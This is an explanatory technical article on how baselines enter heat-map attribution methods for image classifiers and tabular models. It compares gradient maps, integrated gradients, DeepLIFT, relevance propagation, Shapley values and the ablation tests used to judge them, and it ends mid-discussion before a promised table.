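# Zero-information baselines in heat-map explanations of image classifiers, and why they fail on tabular data

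## How a heat map is computed and where the baseline enters

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible class, such as "goldfinch" or "fireboat". A heat map, or saliency map, is laid over the image to show how much each pixel contributed to one of those scores. Each pixel's colour represents a number called its attribution. Developers use heat maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something next to it, and an eye specialist might use one to see which spots on a retinal scan led to a diagnosis. The same calculations work for other models that take a list of numbers. When the input is a row of a table, each column gets an attribution.

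Many heat-map methods compare the input being explained with a second input, the baseline, which should carry no information about the case. For photographs, the baseline is often an all-black image. Tables have no obvious equivalent, because a zero in a column usually records a fact about the person in that row.

### Gradient maps and saturation

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight in this model measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes with a very small change in each pixel's value. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.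 For colour images, the map shows the largest absolute gradient value across each pixel's colour channels.

Computing a gradient heat map requires the network, the image and a choice of class. It needs no baseline because the gradient measures only how the prediction responds to small changes in the image. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a positive gradient means that raising the pixel's colour value would raise the predicted probability. The maps tend to be noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the gradient at a single pixel varied widely as they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice.

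Noise is a nuisance, but saturation is the deeper problem. A model saturates when its output has flattened out, so that a feature with a large overall effect has almost no effect at the margin. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal case, a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output equals x for x between 0 and 1, then stays at 1 for larger x because the ReLU returns 0. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a gradient map would give the model's only feature no importance.

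Large networks behave similarly. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) ran a 22-layer image classifier on a photograph that it labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They also scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness. In every case the score levelled off before full brightness, and for most images it had done so by 20% brightness. The raw scores, taken before the final step that converts them to values between 0 and 1, levelled off too, so that step cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers guessed that gradients shrink once the network has learned a feature well enough.

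The camera example is a single photograph. Blacking out a region also compares the image with black, so the test relied on a baseline to show the flaws of a method that has none. The thirty curves are better evidence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same early flattening in a later network, Inception V4.

### Why a contribution needs a comparison

Even in a linear model, which never saturates, the output's sensitivity to a feature differs from how much of the output is due to that feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with an investor whose capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second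 investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

Those last figures already contain a baseline, since they compare the investor with someone who invested nothing. If we instead compare the investor with someone who put $95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the first investment accounts for $5,250 of the difference and the second still accounts for $10,000, so the second now ranks higher. Both calculations are correct, and we can't tell from the formula for C which comparison the investor had in mind.

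Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. But a neural network needs a value for every pixel, and Ancona and colleagues point out that current architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining. The usual workaround is to substitute a value that imitates the feature's absence, or missingness. Several well-known methods do this, some more explicitly than others.

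Occlusion is the most direct way to compute a heat map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability fell sharply when the square covered a Pomeranian's face, and if the ball in the same picture remained visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". The grey is the baseline, applied to one region at a time. *Applicability Evaluation of Selected xAI Methods for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) applies the same technique to networks that process signal pulses and fills the covered stretch with 0.

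Occlusion is slow because the network must run once for each position of the patch, and Ancona and colleagues show that the map depends on the patch's size. It can also miss features that can substitute for each other. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the output falls to 0 only if both are set to 0. Occluding the inputs one at a time therefore makes both look irrelevant.

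The same paper introduces DeepLIFT, which avoids this. DeepLIFT runs the network on the image and on a baseline, which its inventors call the reference, and records every unit's activation both times. Working backwards from the output, it then distributes the difference between the two outputs to the units below according to how far each one moved from its reference value. At a ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the capped sum, with a reference of (0, 0), each input receives 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

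Layer-wise relevance propagation has no obvious baseline. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that passes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit's share is divided among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues meant the resulting values as contributions relative to a baseline of maximal uncertainty, where the classifier's output is 0 and favours neither answer.

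The common rule, known as the epsilon rule, computes something a little different. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, it gives the same attributions as multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence in another way. Multiplying by the pixel's value amounts to measuring from an input of all zeros. That input is certain to produce a neutral prediction only under special conditions, for example when the network has no additive constants and each of its nonlinear parts returns 0 for 0. Ancona and colleagues report, however, that the output is often near zero anyway.

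An all-zero input also represents a specific image, which depends on the preprocessing. Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every photograph, which makes zero that average image. Someone who runs relevance propagation without choosing a baseline is still using the all-zero input as one, so it would help to check what image it represents.

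### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the gradient but collects it at many points between the baseline and the image. Write F for the class score, x for the image and x′ for the baseline. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

It helps to read this from the inside out.

- x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two inputs. At α = 0 it is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the image, and at α = 0.3 every pixel has gone 30% of the way. With a black baseline the blends are dimmed copies of the photograph.
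- ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, taken at that blend.
- The integral averages this gradient over all blends from α = 0 to α = 1.
- (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is the distance that pixel i travels along the way.

So the attribution is an average slope times a distance. In the ReLU example, the distance is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise the gradient map missed. Because the slope is multiplied by the distance, a pixel that equals the baseline gets 0, however much the model depends on it.

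A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced blends:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With m = 1, the only blend is the image itself, and the ReLU example gives 0 again. With m = 5, the blends lie at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two are on the slope, so the sum is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 25, the sum is 0.96. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was very nonlinear.

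The exact attributions satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. To check whether m was large enough, one compares the sum of the computed attributions with this difference and, if the gap is large, repeats the calculation with more steps. What counts as large is a matter of judgement, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output.

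Completeness follows from the chain rule. When α grows by a tiny amount dα along the path from x′ to x, each pixel moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times movement. From α = 0 to α = 1, these changes add up to F(x) − F(x′), and each pixel's part of that total is its attribution. This holds for any baseline x′, provided F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which is true of ordinary networks.

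Completeness holds whether the baseline is a black image, random noise or a photograph of some other animal. If the attributions sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, that shows the arithmetic has converged, but it is no evidence that the baseline was sensible. Sundararajan and colleagues still recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the image's own score and a reader can mostly ignore the baseline.

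DeepLIFT approximates the same average slope in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that its attributions agreed closely with those of integrated gradients on most of the networks they tested. The two methods diverged on a network that multiplies features together, where DeepLIFT can lose completeness. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function differently, whereas integrated gradients depends only on the function.

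### Shapley values with baseline values

Integrated gradients requires a gradient, and many models used on tabular data have no useful one. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, and its output changes in jumps. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that integrated gradients does not apply to tree ensembles. The usual tool for tabular data is the Shapley value, a 1950s method for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists it among the most popular approaches to explaining a model.

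The version with baseline values works as follows. Start with the baseline row. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and credit each feature with the change in output at the moment of its switch. Do this for every possible order and average the credits. As a formula, with N for the set of all features and S for a subset of them,

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

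Here v(S) is the model's output for a hybrid row that has the actual values for the features in S and the baseline values for all the others. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. Completeness again holds for any baseline. Within one order, the successive changes take the output from its value at the baseline to its value at the actual row, so they add up to the difference, and so do their averages over all orders.

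For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline value, as with integrated gradients. The common variant uses the feature's mean over the data as the baseline. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives the resulting attribution as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the coefficient, xᵢ is the feature's value, and μᵢ is its mean.

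*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) applies Shapley values to a tree ensemble that predicts credit default, a typical application. For one loan, the model predicted 1.00, against an average of 0.53 over the data set. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.47 among the columns, with 0.36 going to the loan's current unpaid balance. The prediction is compared with an average over many rows, not with a single baseline row.

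The main practical drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they need. A table with k columns has 2ᵏ subsets of columns to evaluate, or 1,024 for ten columns and over a million for twenty. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients ordinarily takes a few hundred at most. This partly explains why integrated gradients is common for images and Shapley values for tables.

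### One baseline, two answers

The two methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, using baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). If a bank lends the smaller of what an applicant's income supports (x₁) and what the collateral supports (x₂), in units of $100,000, this applicant gets $100,000.

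Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 3). Income is the smaller number all along that line and so limits the loan. The slope is therefore 1 for income and 0 for collateral, and the attributions are (1, 0). The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which income and collateral can switch from their baseline values to their actual ones. If income switches first, the loan stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises to 1 only when collateral switches, so collateral gets the credit. If collateral switches first, the loan stays at min(0, 3) = 0 until income switches, so income gets the credit. The average is (0.5, 0.5).

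Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. But Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give all the credit to the smaller input, because a minimum depends on both inputs, and they devised a variant of DeepLIFT that splits the credit equally. It seems that (1, 0) suits an applicant who wants to know which limit was binding, and (0.5, 0.5) suits one who wants to know what the loan required.

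The methods also run the model on different intermediate inputs. Integrated gradients uses blends, while the Shapley value uses hybrids such as (1, 0) and (0, 3). In an image, a hybrid has real pixels scattered among black ones. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that some hybrids would be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and that this could make the attributions worse.

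Changing the baseline has a larger effect than changing the method, at least in this example. Every row below uses the same applicant and loan.

| Baseline (income, collateral) | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both methods attribute the whole loan to income when the baseline is an applicant with the same collateral and no income, and to collateral when the baseline is an applicant with the same income and no collateral. Each row satisfies completeness, but the meaning of its numbers depends on the comparison, which the arithmetic cannot supply. Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline has to be a value the model accepts, so it is always also a value that a real case could have. No choice of method removes this ambiguity, and an applicant with no collateral and an applicant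 whose collateral the bank never recorded both enter the formula as 0.

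## Choosing a baseline for images

Photographs have the same ambiguity, but black is still the usual baseline for image classifiers. The argument for black comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who set two conditions for a good baseline when they introduced integrated gradients.

### A near-zero score and no signal

Their first condition is that the baseline should score near zero for the class being explained. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

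A baseline needs more than a near-zero score, because an adversarial example, an image with tiny, carefully chosen changes that mislead a classifier, can have one too. Suppose a developer wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "elephant". The developer could slightly adjust the pixels of a microscope photograph until its elephant score is zero, but the image would still look like a microscope. Integrated gradients depends on the difference between the two images, so the outline of the microscope could appear in a heat map that should explain the "elephant" label.

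The second condition rules this out. The baseline should "convey a complete absence of signal", so that the features in the map belong to the input alone. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the black image met both conditions because it scored near zero on image networks and a person would see no objects in it. They acknowledged that an image of random noise contains no objects either, but noted that black may give cleaner edges in the heat map. This preference concerns the map's appearance, and cleaner edges do not necessarily make a map more faithful to the network.

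Only the first condition comes with a measurement. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci et al., 2025) observes that researchers usually judge neutrality by eye, picking images that mean nothing to a human observer. It adds that baselines can all be neutral for the network and still lead to very different attributions. The score check also covers only one class. If a classifier's 1,000 class probabilities add up to 1 and it gives a black image an elephant score of 0.0001, it must assign the remaining 0.9999 to the other 999 classes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) found that its network confidently predicted a class for most baseline images.

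Morasso and colleagues propose placing the baseline on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. Their algorithm samples points on that boundary and picks one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data, so its value for photographs is unknown. An image on the boundary between "elephant" and "microscope" need not look empty.

### Blindness to the baseline colour

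The best-known objection to black needs only two pixels to explain. Let each pixel have a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2(1 − x₁) + x₂

The score rises as the first pixel gets darker and as the second gets lighter, and the first has twice the effect. The input (0, 1), a black pixel next to a white one, has the highest possible score, 3. Because the model is linear, each pixel's attribution is again its coefficient times its difference from the baseline.

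| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Most distant image (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each pair of attributions is complete because it adds up to 3 minus the baseline's score. With a black baseline, though, the more important pixel gets an attribution of zero, and someone who saw only that map would conclude that the model doesn't use it. With a white baseline, the other pixel gets zero instead.

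The black image's score is not near zero in this example, but the problem remains even when it is. If we subtract 2 from the model's output, the black image scores exactly 0 and the attributions are still (0, 1). A baseline can therefore meet the first condition and still produce this kind of blindness.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, shows the same effect in a photograph of a killer whale. Inception V4 classified the photograph correctly and with high confidence, but integrated gradients with a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of the animal. An interactive figure in the article lets readers choose any colour from a photograph as the baseline. Pixels of that colour are then not highlighted in the heat map, even when they belong to the main object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives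 black pixels on a car and grey pixels on a house as examples of this problem.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) point out in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that the problem also affects nearly black pixels, which are so close to the baseline that only a disproportionately large gradient can give them a noticeable attribution. When they used photographs with altered brightness or saturation, the black-baseline maps missed the hull of a boat and the top of a boot. These are single examples, but the zero attribution for exactly black pixels follows from the formula.

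The effect also occurs within each colour channel. A pure red pixel differs from black only in its red channel, so its lack of green and blue receives no attribution, even though that lack is what makes it red.

### Should a missing feature receive anything?

Defenders of the black baseline reply that black pixels are meant to receive zero importance. If black means "missing", a map should not highlight black pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts that representing missing features is central to what a baseline is.

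Sundararajan and Taly (2018) used the point to answer a criticism by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who had taken a network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and randomized its weights layer by layer. The sizes of the integrated-gradients attributions before and after had a rank correlation of nearly 1, which suggested that the maps hardly depended on what the network had learned.

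Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so a black baseline gives them zero attribution for any network, trained or random. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between two maps. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers correlate above 0.8 when half of their entries are zero in the same places. They then compared maps for 50 digits using only the non-black pixels, and the correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer. It levelled off at about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image. When they also kept the signs of the attributions, it fell to 0.

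This answers that criticism well, though Sundararajan and Taly note that it does not show the maps to be trustworthy. It also means that the black baseline determines nearly 80% of a digit's map before anyone runs the network. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether black represents an absence in the images being explained. In MNIST, black is the absence of ink, which can itself be evidence of which digit is shown.

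In an experiment by Ancona and colleagues on images of digits, the all-zero baseline was mid-grey, not black. For an image of the digit 0, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, which is a reasonable clue that the digit is a 0. With a black baseline, those black pixels would have received zero attribution. They also replaced pixels one at a time with the baseline mid-grey, starting with the highest attributions. After about 20 pixels, the integrated-gradients order changed the network's output more than an order based on occluding single pixels, which had given the middle little weight. Using the baseline colour for the replacements may have favoured integrated gradients, but it still seems that the network used the empty space.

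The defenders' reply is weaker still for the killer whale, where the black patches are part of what the animal looks like.

### When zero is not black

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks to test whether a heat map depends on how a developer encodes the pixels. The first classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

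Kindermans and colleagues did not retrain the second network. They copied the first and adjusted only the constants in its first layer. If a unit in that layer computes wᵀx + b, where w is its list of weights, and every image x becomes x + m, then changing the constant to b − wᵀm gives

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

The shift m cancels at the first layer, so everything after that layer is the same in both networks. They give the same output for every digit, have the same gradients and are both 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore produce the same heat map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

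Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. Zero is black in the first network and white in the second, so in the second network the strokes match the baseline and the background doesn't. The first two rows of the two-pixel table show the same change. Layer-wise relevance propagation and multiplying the gradient by the input failed in the same way. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data set as the baseline, the baseline shifted with the data and the maps matched.

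That definition also failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every digit, instead of a constant, and again adjusted the first layer to cancel it. A uniform image no longer corresponded to a blank one, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat maps. In a last experiment, they designed a shift to make a drawing of a cat appear in the maps, limiting it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The maps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit with both the all-zero and lowest-value baselines. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It derives its reference point from how the training data vary, so it compensates for the shift.

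The cat is alarming, but it appears only when the images are shifted and the baseline isn't. If the baseline x′ also becomes x′ + m, the differences between image and baseline stay the same, every blend of the two shifts by m, and the first layer cancels the shift, so integrated gradients gives the original map for any m. Kindermans and colleagues agree that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but object that this requires knowing the transformation in each case. The safest approach for a developer with access to the code is to choose the baseline as a picture and preprocess it in the same way as the photographs. Someone who receives only a finished heat map and the words "zero baseline" can't tell what the image was compared with.

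### Average images and random noise

A white baseline has the same fault for white objects as a black one has for black objects. The average training image has a similar problem, although it seems more principled because it comes from the data. Averaging thousands of photographs with objects in different places leaves very little detail, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the average of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train many classifiers, as a uniform grey image. The grey is in the middle of the brightness range, so no pixel can be as far from it as white is from black, but a grey object will still fade from the map. A uniform grey image is also an unusual photograph, even though its pixel values are typical.

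A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value from the valid range, so its blind spots are scattered at random rather than tied to one colour. In a greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, about one mid-tone pixel in ten will lie within 0.05 of its baseline value and receive little attribution. Choi and colleagues found that maps with a noise baseline gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends averaging the maps from many random images, which removes most of the blind spots but takes more computation.

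A Gaussian noise baseline can mean two things. Some researchers use an image of pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues instead add noise to the photograph, so each baseline pixel is centred on the real pixel's value. A pixel's distance from the baseline is then random and, apart from the limits of the valid range, does not depend on its colour. With only a little noise, however, the object is still visible in the baseline, so the image and the baseline have nearly the same score and the attributions sum to almost zero. Every blend also lies close to the photograph, so the saturation that affects plain gradients can return. With a lot of noise, the baseline approaches uniform noise, and researchers have to decide how much noise is enough.

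### Blur, the most distant image and an optimised baseline

A heavily blurred copy of the photograph matches what people mean by missing detail and keeps the overall colours. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* took the idea from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who had used blurring to delete parts of an image. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so a pixel in the middle of a smooth area barely changes and gets little attribution, however much the network depends on it. A single-colour baseline instead gives little attribution to pixels of that colour.

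Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, compared baselines on a classifier that separates apples from oranges. Both fruits are round, so they expected the colour of the whole fruit to matter. Maps with a blurred baseline mostly highlighted the edges, which suggests that the classifier relied on shape. Maps with all-black and all-white baselines often highlighted the background. They judged the maps against their own expectation, which is plausible for two classes that differ mainly in colour but doesn't prove what the classifier had learned.

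Blur may also fail to lower the score. Choi and colleagues note that networks trained on deliberately blurred photographs can give a blurred image a score at least as high as the sharp one's. When the photograph was already out of focus, they found no meaningful features using the blurred baseline.

The most distant image is meant to fix colour blindness. Each pixel value moves to whichever end of the valid range is farther away, so dark values become white and light values become black. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, and in the two-pixel model this gives attributions of (2, 1), which match the coefficients. On a real photograph, however, the result is a high-contrast negative in which the outlines of objects can remain visible, so this baseline fails the second condition more clearly than black does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*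 argues that it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent missingness at all.

Choi and colleagues compute a new baseline for each photograph instead of using a fixed recipe. They copy the network and train the copy for one step in the wrong direction, so that it partly "unlearns" the image. Then they search for a small change to the photograph that makes the original network respond to it as the altered copy responds to the unchanged photograph. The changed photograph is the baseline. They argue that a nearby baseline keeps the path short and the gradients along it steady. On ResNet-18, a standard network, the rank correlation between position along the path and confidence in the class was 0.97 with their method, compared with 0.69 for ordinary integrated gradients.

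That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the search is designed to find a baseline with lower confidence. The method also resembles the adversarial construction that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about, since it lowers a score with a small, carefully computed change. The search starts from the photograph being explained, so no microscope can appear in the map. But each pixel's attribution is now proportional to how much the search changed it, so the map may partly show where the network is easiest to fool.

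### Comparing the baselines by experiment

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to settle the choice of baseline with tests on Inception V4, which correctly labels over 80% of the ImageNet validation images. They computed heat maps for 1,000 correctly classified test images with each of their baselines and with expected gradients, which averages over many training images used as baselines. Then they ran two kinds of ablation test.

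In the first kind of test, the researchers replaced the pixels with the highest attributions, once with average values and once with blurred ones, and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. A faster fall counts in favour of the baseline. Because neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a single replaced pixel showed, in the second kind of test they replaced a whole box around the map's centre of mass. Both kinds of test used random maps as a control.

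When Sturmfels and colleagues replaced individual pixels, uniform noise and the training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the replacements were blurred. An ablation test has to replace the missing pixels with something, so it can favour a baseline that uses the same replacement. In the box test, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the photograph. The researchers did not choose a best baseline. They had set the strength of the blur and of the Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily, and they asked whether uniform noise would have done even better with noise as the replacement.

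Judging the maps by eye is not a reliable way to choose a baseline. The same article describes a network trained on digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicated the correct answer. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced a map that looked sensible because it traced the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

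A more recent comparison suggests that the choice of baseline greatly affects measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet images, using a score that combines the effects of adding and removing highly ranked pixels. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the baseline to the image, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with the same baselines, so part of the sensitivity may come from the straight path that integrated gradients uses. The ranking of the baselines also reversed, with zero worst for integrated gradients and best for the new method, so there is little basis for calling any of the three the best in general.

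### A realistic image of a rival class

All of these baselines are for explaining why an image is an apple. An empty baseline is a poor fit when a user wants to know why the classifier chose "apple" and not "orange". Explaining the apple score minus the orange score gives nearly the same map as explaining the apple score alone. As Shih and colleagues point out, the orange score probably stays near zero all the way from a black image to a photograph of an apple. In their tests, maps with an all-zero baseline varied only slightly when they changed the rival class.

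The GANMEX method uses a realistic image of the rival class as the baseline. The classifier should assign this image to the rival class, and the image should be as close as possible to the input. To explain why a handwritten 0 is not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The baseline then differs from the input only in the pixels that distinguish a 0 from a 6.

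GANMEX, a method by Shih and colleagues, produces the baseline image with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones, so the pictures become more realistic. GANMEX adds the classifier under explanation to this training, along with a penalty for straying from the input. Including the classifier proved essential. When the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, GANMEX's baselines and heat maps changed, but those from a GAN trained without the classifier did not, although its baselines looked similar. Heat maps from the all-zero baseline kept the shape of the digit throughout, as one would expect from Sundararajan and Taly's account of shared zeros.

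For a numerical test, Shih and colleagues pasted objects onto background scenes and treated each pairing of object and scene as a class. The attributions should fall on the object if two classes share a scene, and on the scene if they share an object. The table gives the average size of the attributions in the shared area divided by their average size in the area that differs. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means that the average size is the same in both areas.

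| Baseline for integrated gradients | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both columns. But when only the scene differed, its score was still slightly above 1, so even its maps put as much weight on the object, which could not distinguish the classes, as on the scene. In that case, random images of the rival class did almost as well as GANMEX without needing an image generator.

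A rival-class baseline deliberately contains signal, so Sundararajan and colleagues' warning about the microscope applies. Shih and colleagues saw this happen when they used the nearest training image as the baseline, and features of the baseline fruit appeared in the map of a different fruit. GANMEX reduces the problem by keeping the baseline close to the input, but the user then has to trust a second network, whose quality depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task.

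The approach is easiest to justify when there are only two classes. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies it to microscope slides of tissue, comparing tumour slides with patches from tumour-free ones. The classifier receives numerical summaries of the patches instead of pixels, so a baseline of zeros may have an unintended meaning. A baseline averaged over the data set tends to favour the more common class, and randomly chosen patches may come from the same class as the slide. With a thousand classes, each competing class needs its own map, and Shih and colleagues leave open how to use their baselines to explain one class against all the others together.

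## Testing whether a baseline image carries no information

A black or grey image may still carry information for a classifier, even though it looks empty to a person. The simplest test is to run the classifier on the baseline as if it were a photograph. If the image carried no information, the scores for all classes would be almost equal. Most of the eight common baselines that Picard and colleagues tried on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet failed this test.

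A baseline that passes can still mislead, because occlusion and Shapley values mix it with the photograph, and those mixtures need testing as well.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Picard and colleagues focused mainly on the ablation tests used to compare heat-map methods. The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, as Sturmfels and colleagues did, and adds up the class scores at each step, so a low total is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a high total is better.

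The researchers scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated the test with 11 baselines. Some were plain colours, such as zero or the average colour of the data set. Others were noise, shuffled pixels, or images with scrambled frequencies. The Deletion ranking changed so much between baselines that someone could choose one to favour a particular method. Rankings for a vision transformer, a different type of network, were just as unstable.

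Insertion ranked the methods more consistently. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly restored image was from the nearest training image, using the network's internal activations instead of raw pixels. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Deletion, which starts from the intact photograph, got most of its score from fairly normal images. So a method can do well on Insertion by quickly restoring enough of the photograph for the network to recognise it as a photograph, and the consistent ranking may be weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary photographs.

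Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score to get a steadier ranking of explanation methods. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 baselines, the ranking still depended on the baseline. They suspect that the earlier tests looked stable because none of the baselines used in them removed much information.

### Why ablation tests cannot choose the baseline

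The instability occurs even without a deep network, as in the earlier two-pixel model, 2(1 − x₁) + x₂, with a black first pixel and a white second one. Integrated gradients ranks the white pixel first with a black baseline and the black pixel first with a white baseline. The table shows the results of running Deletion on both maps, with replaced pixels filled with either black or white. Each cell gives the model's outputs after one and two replacements, followed by their sum.

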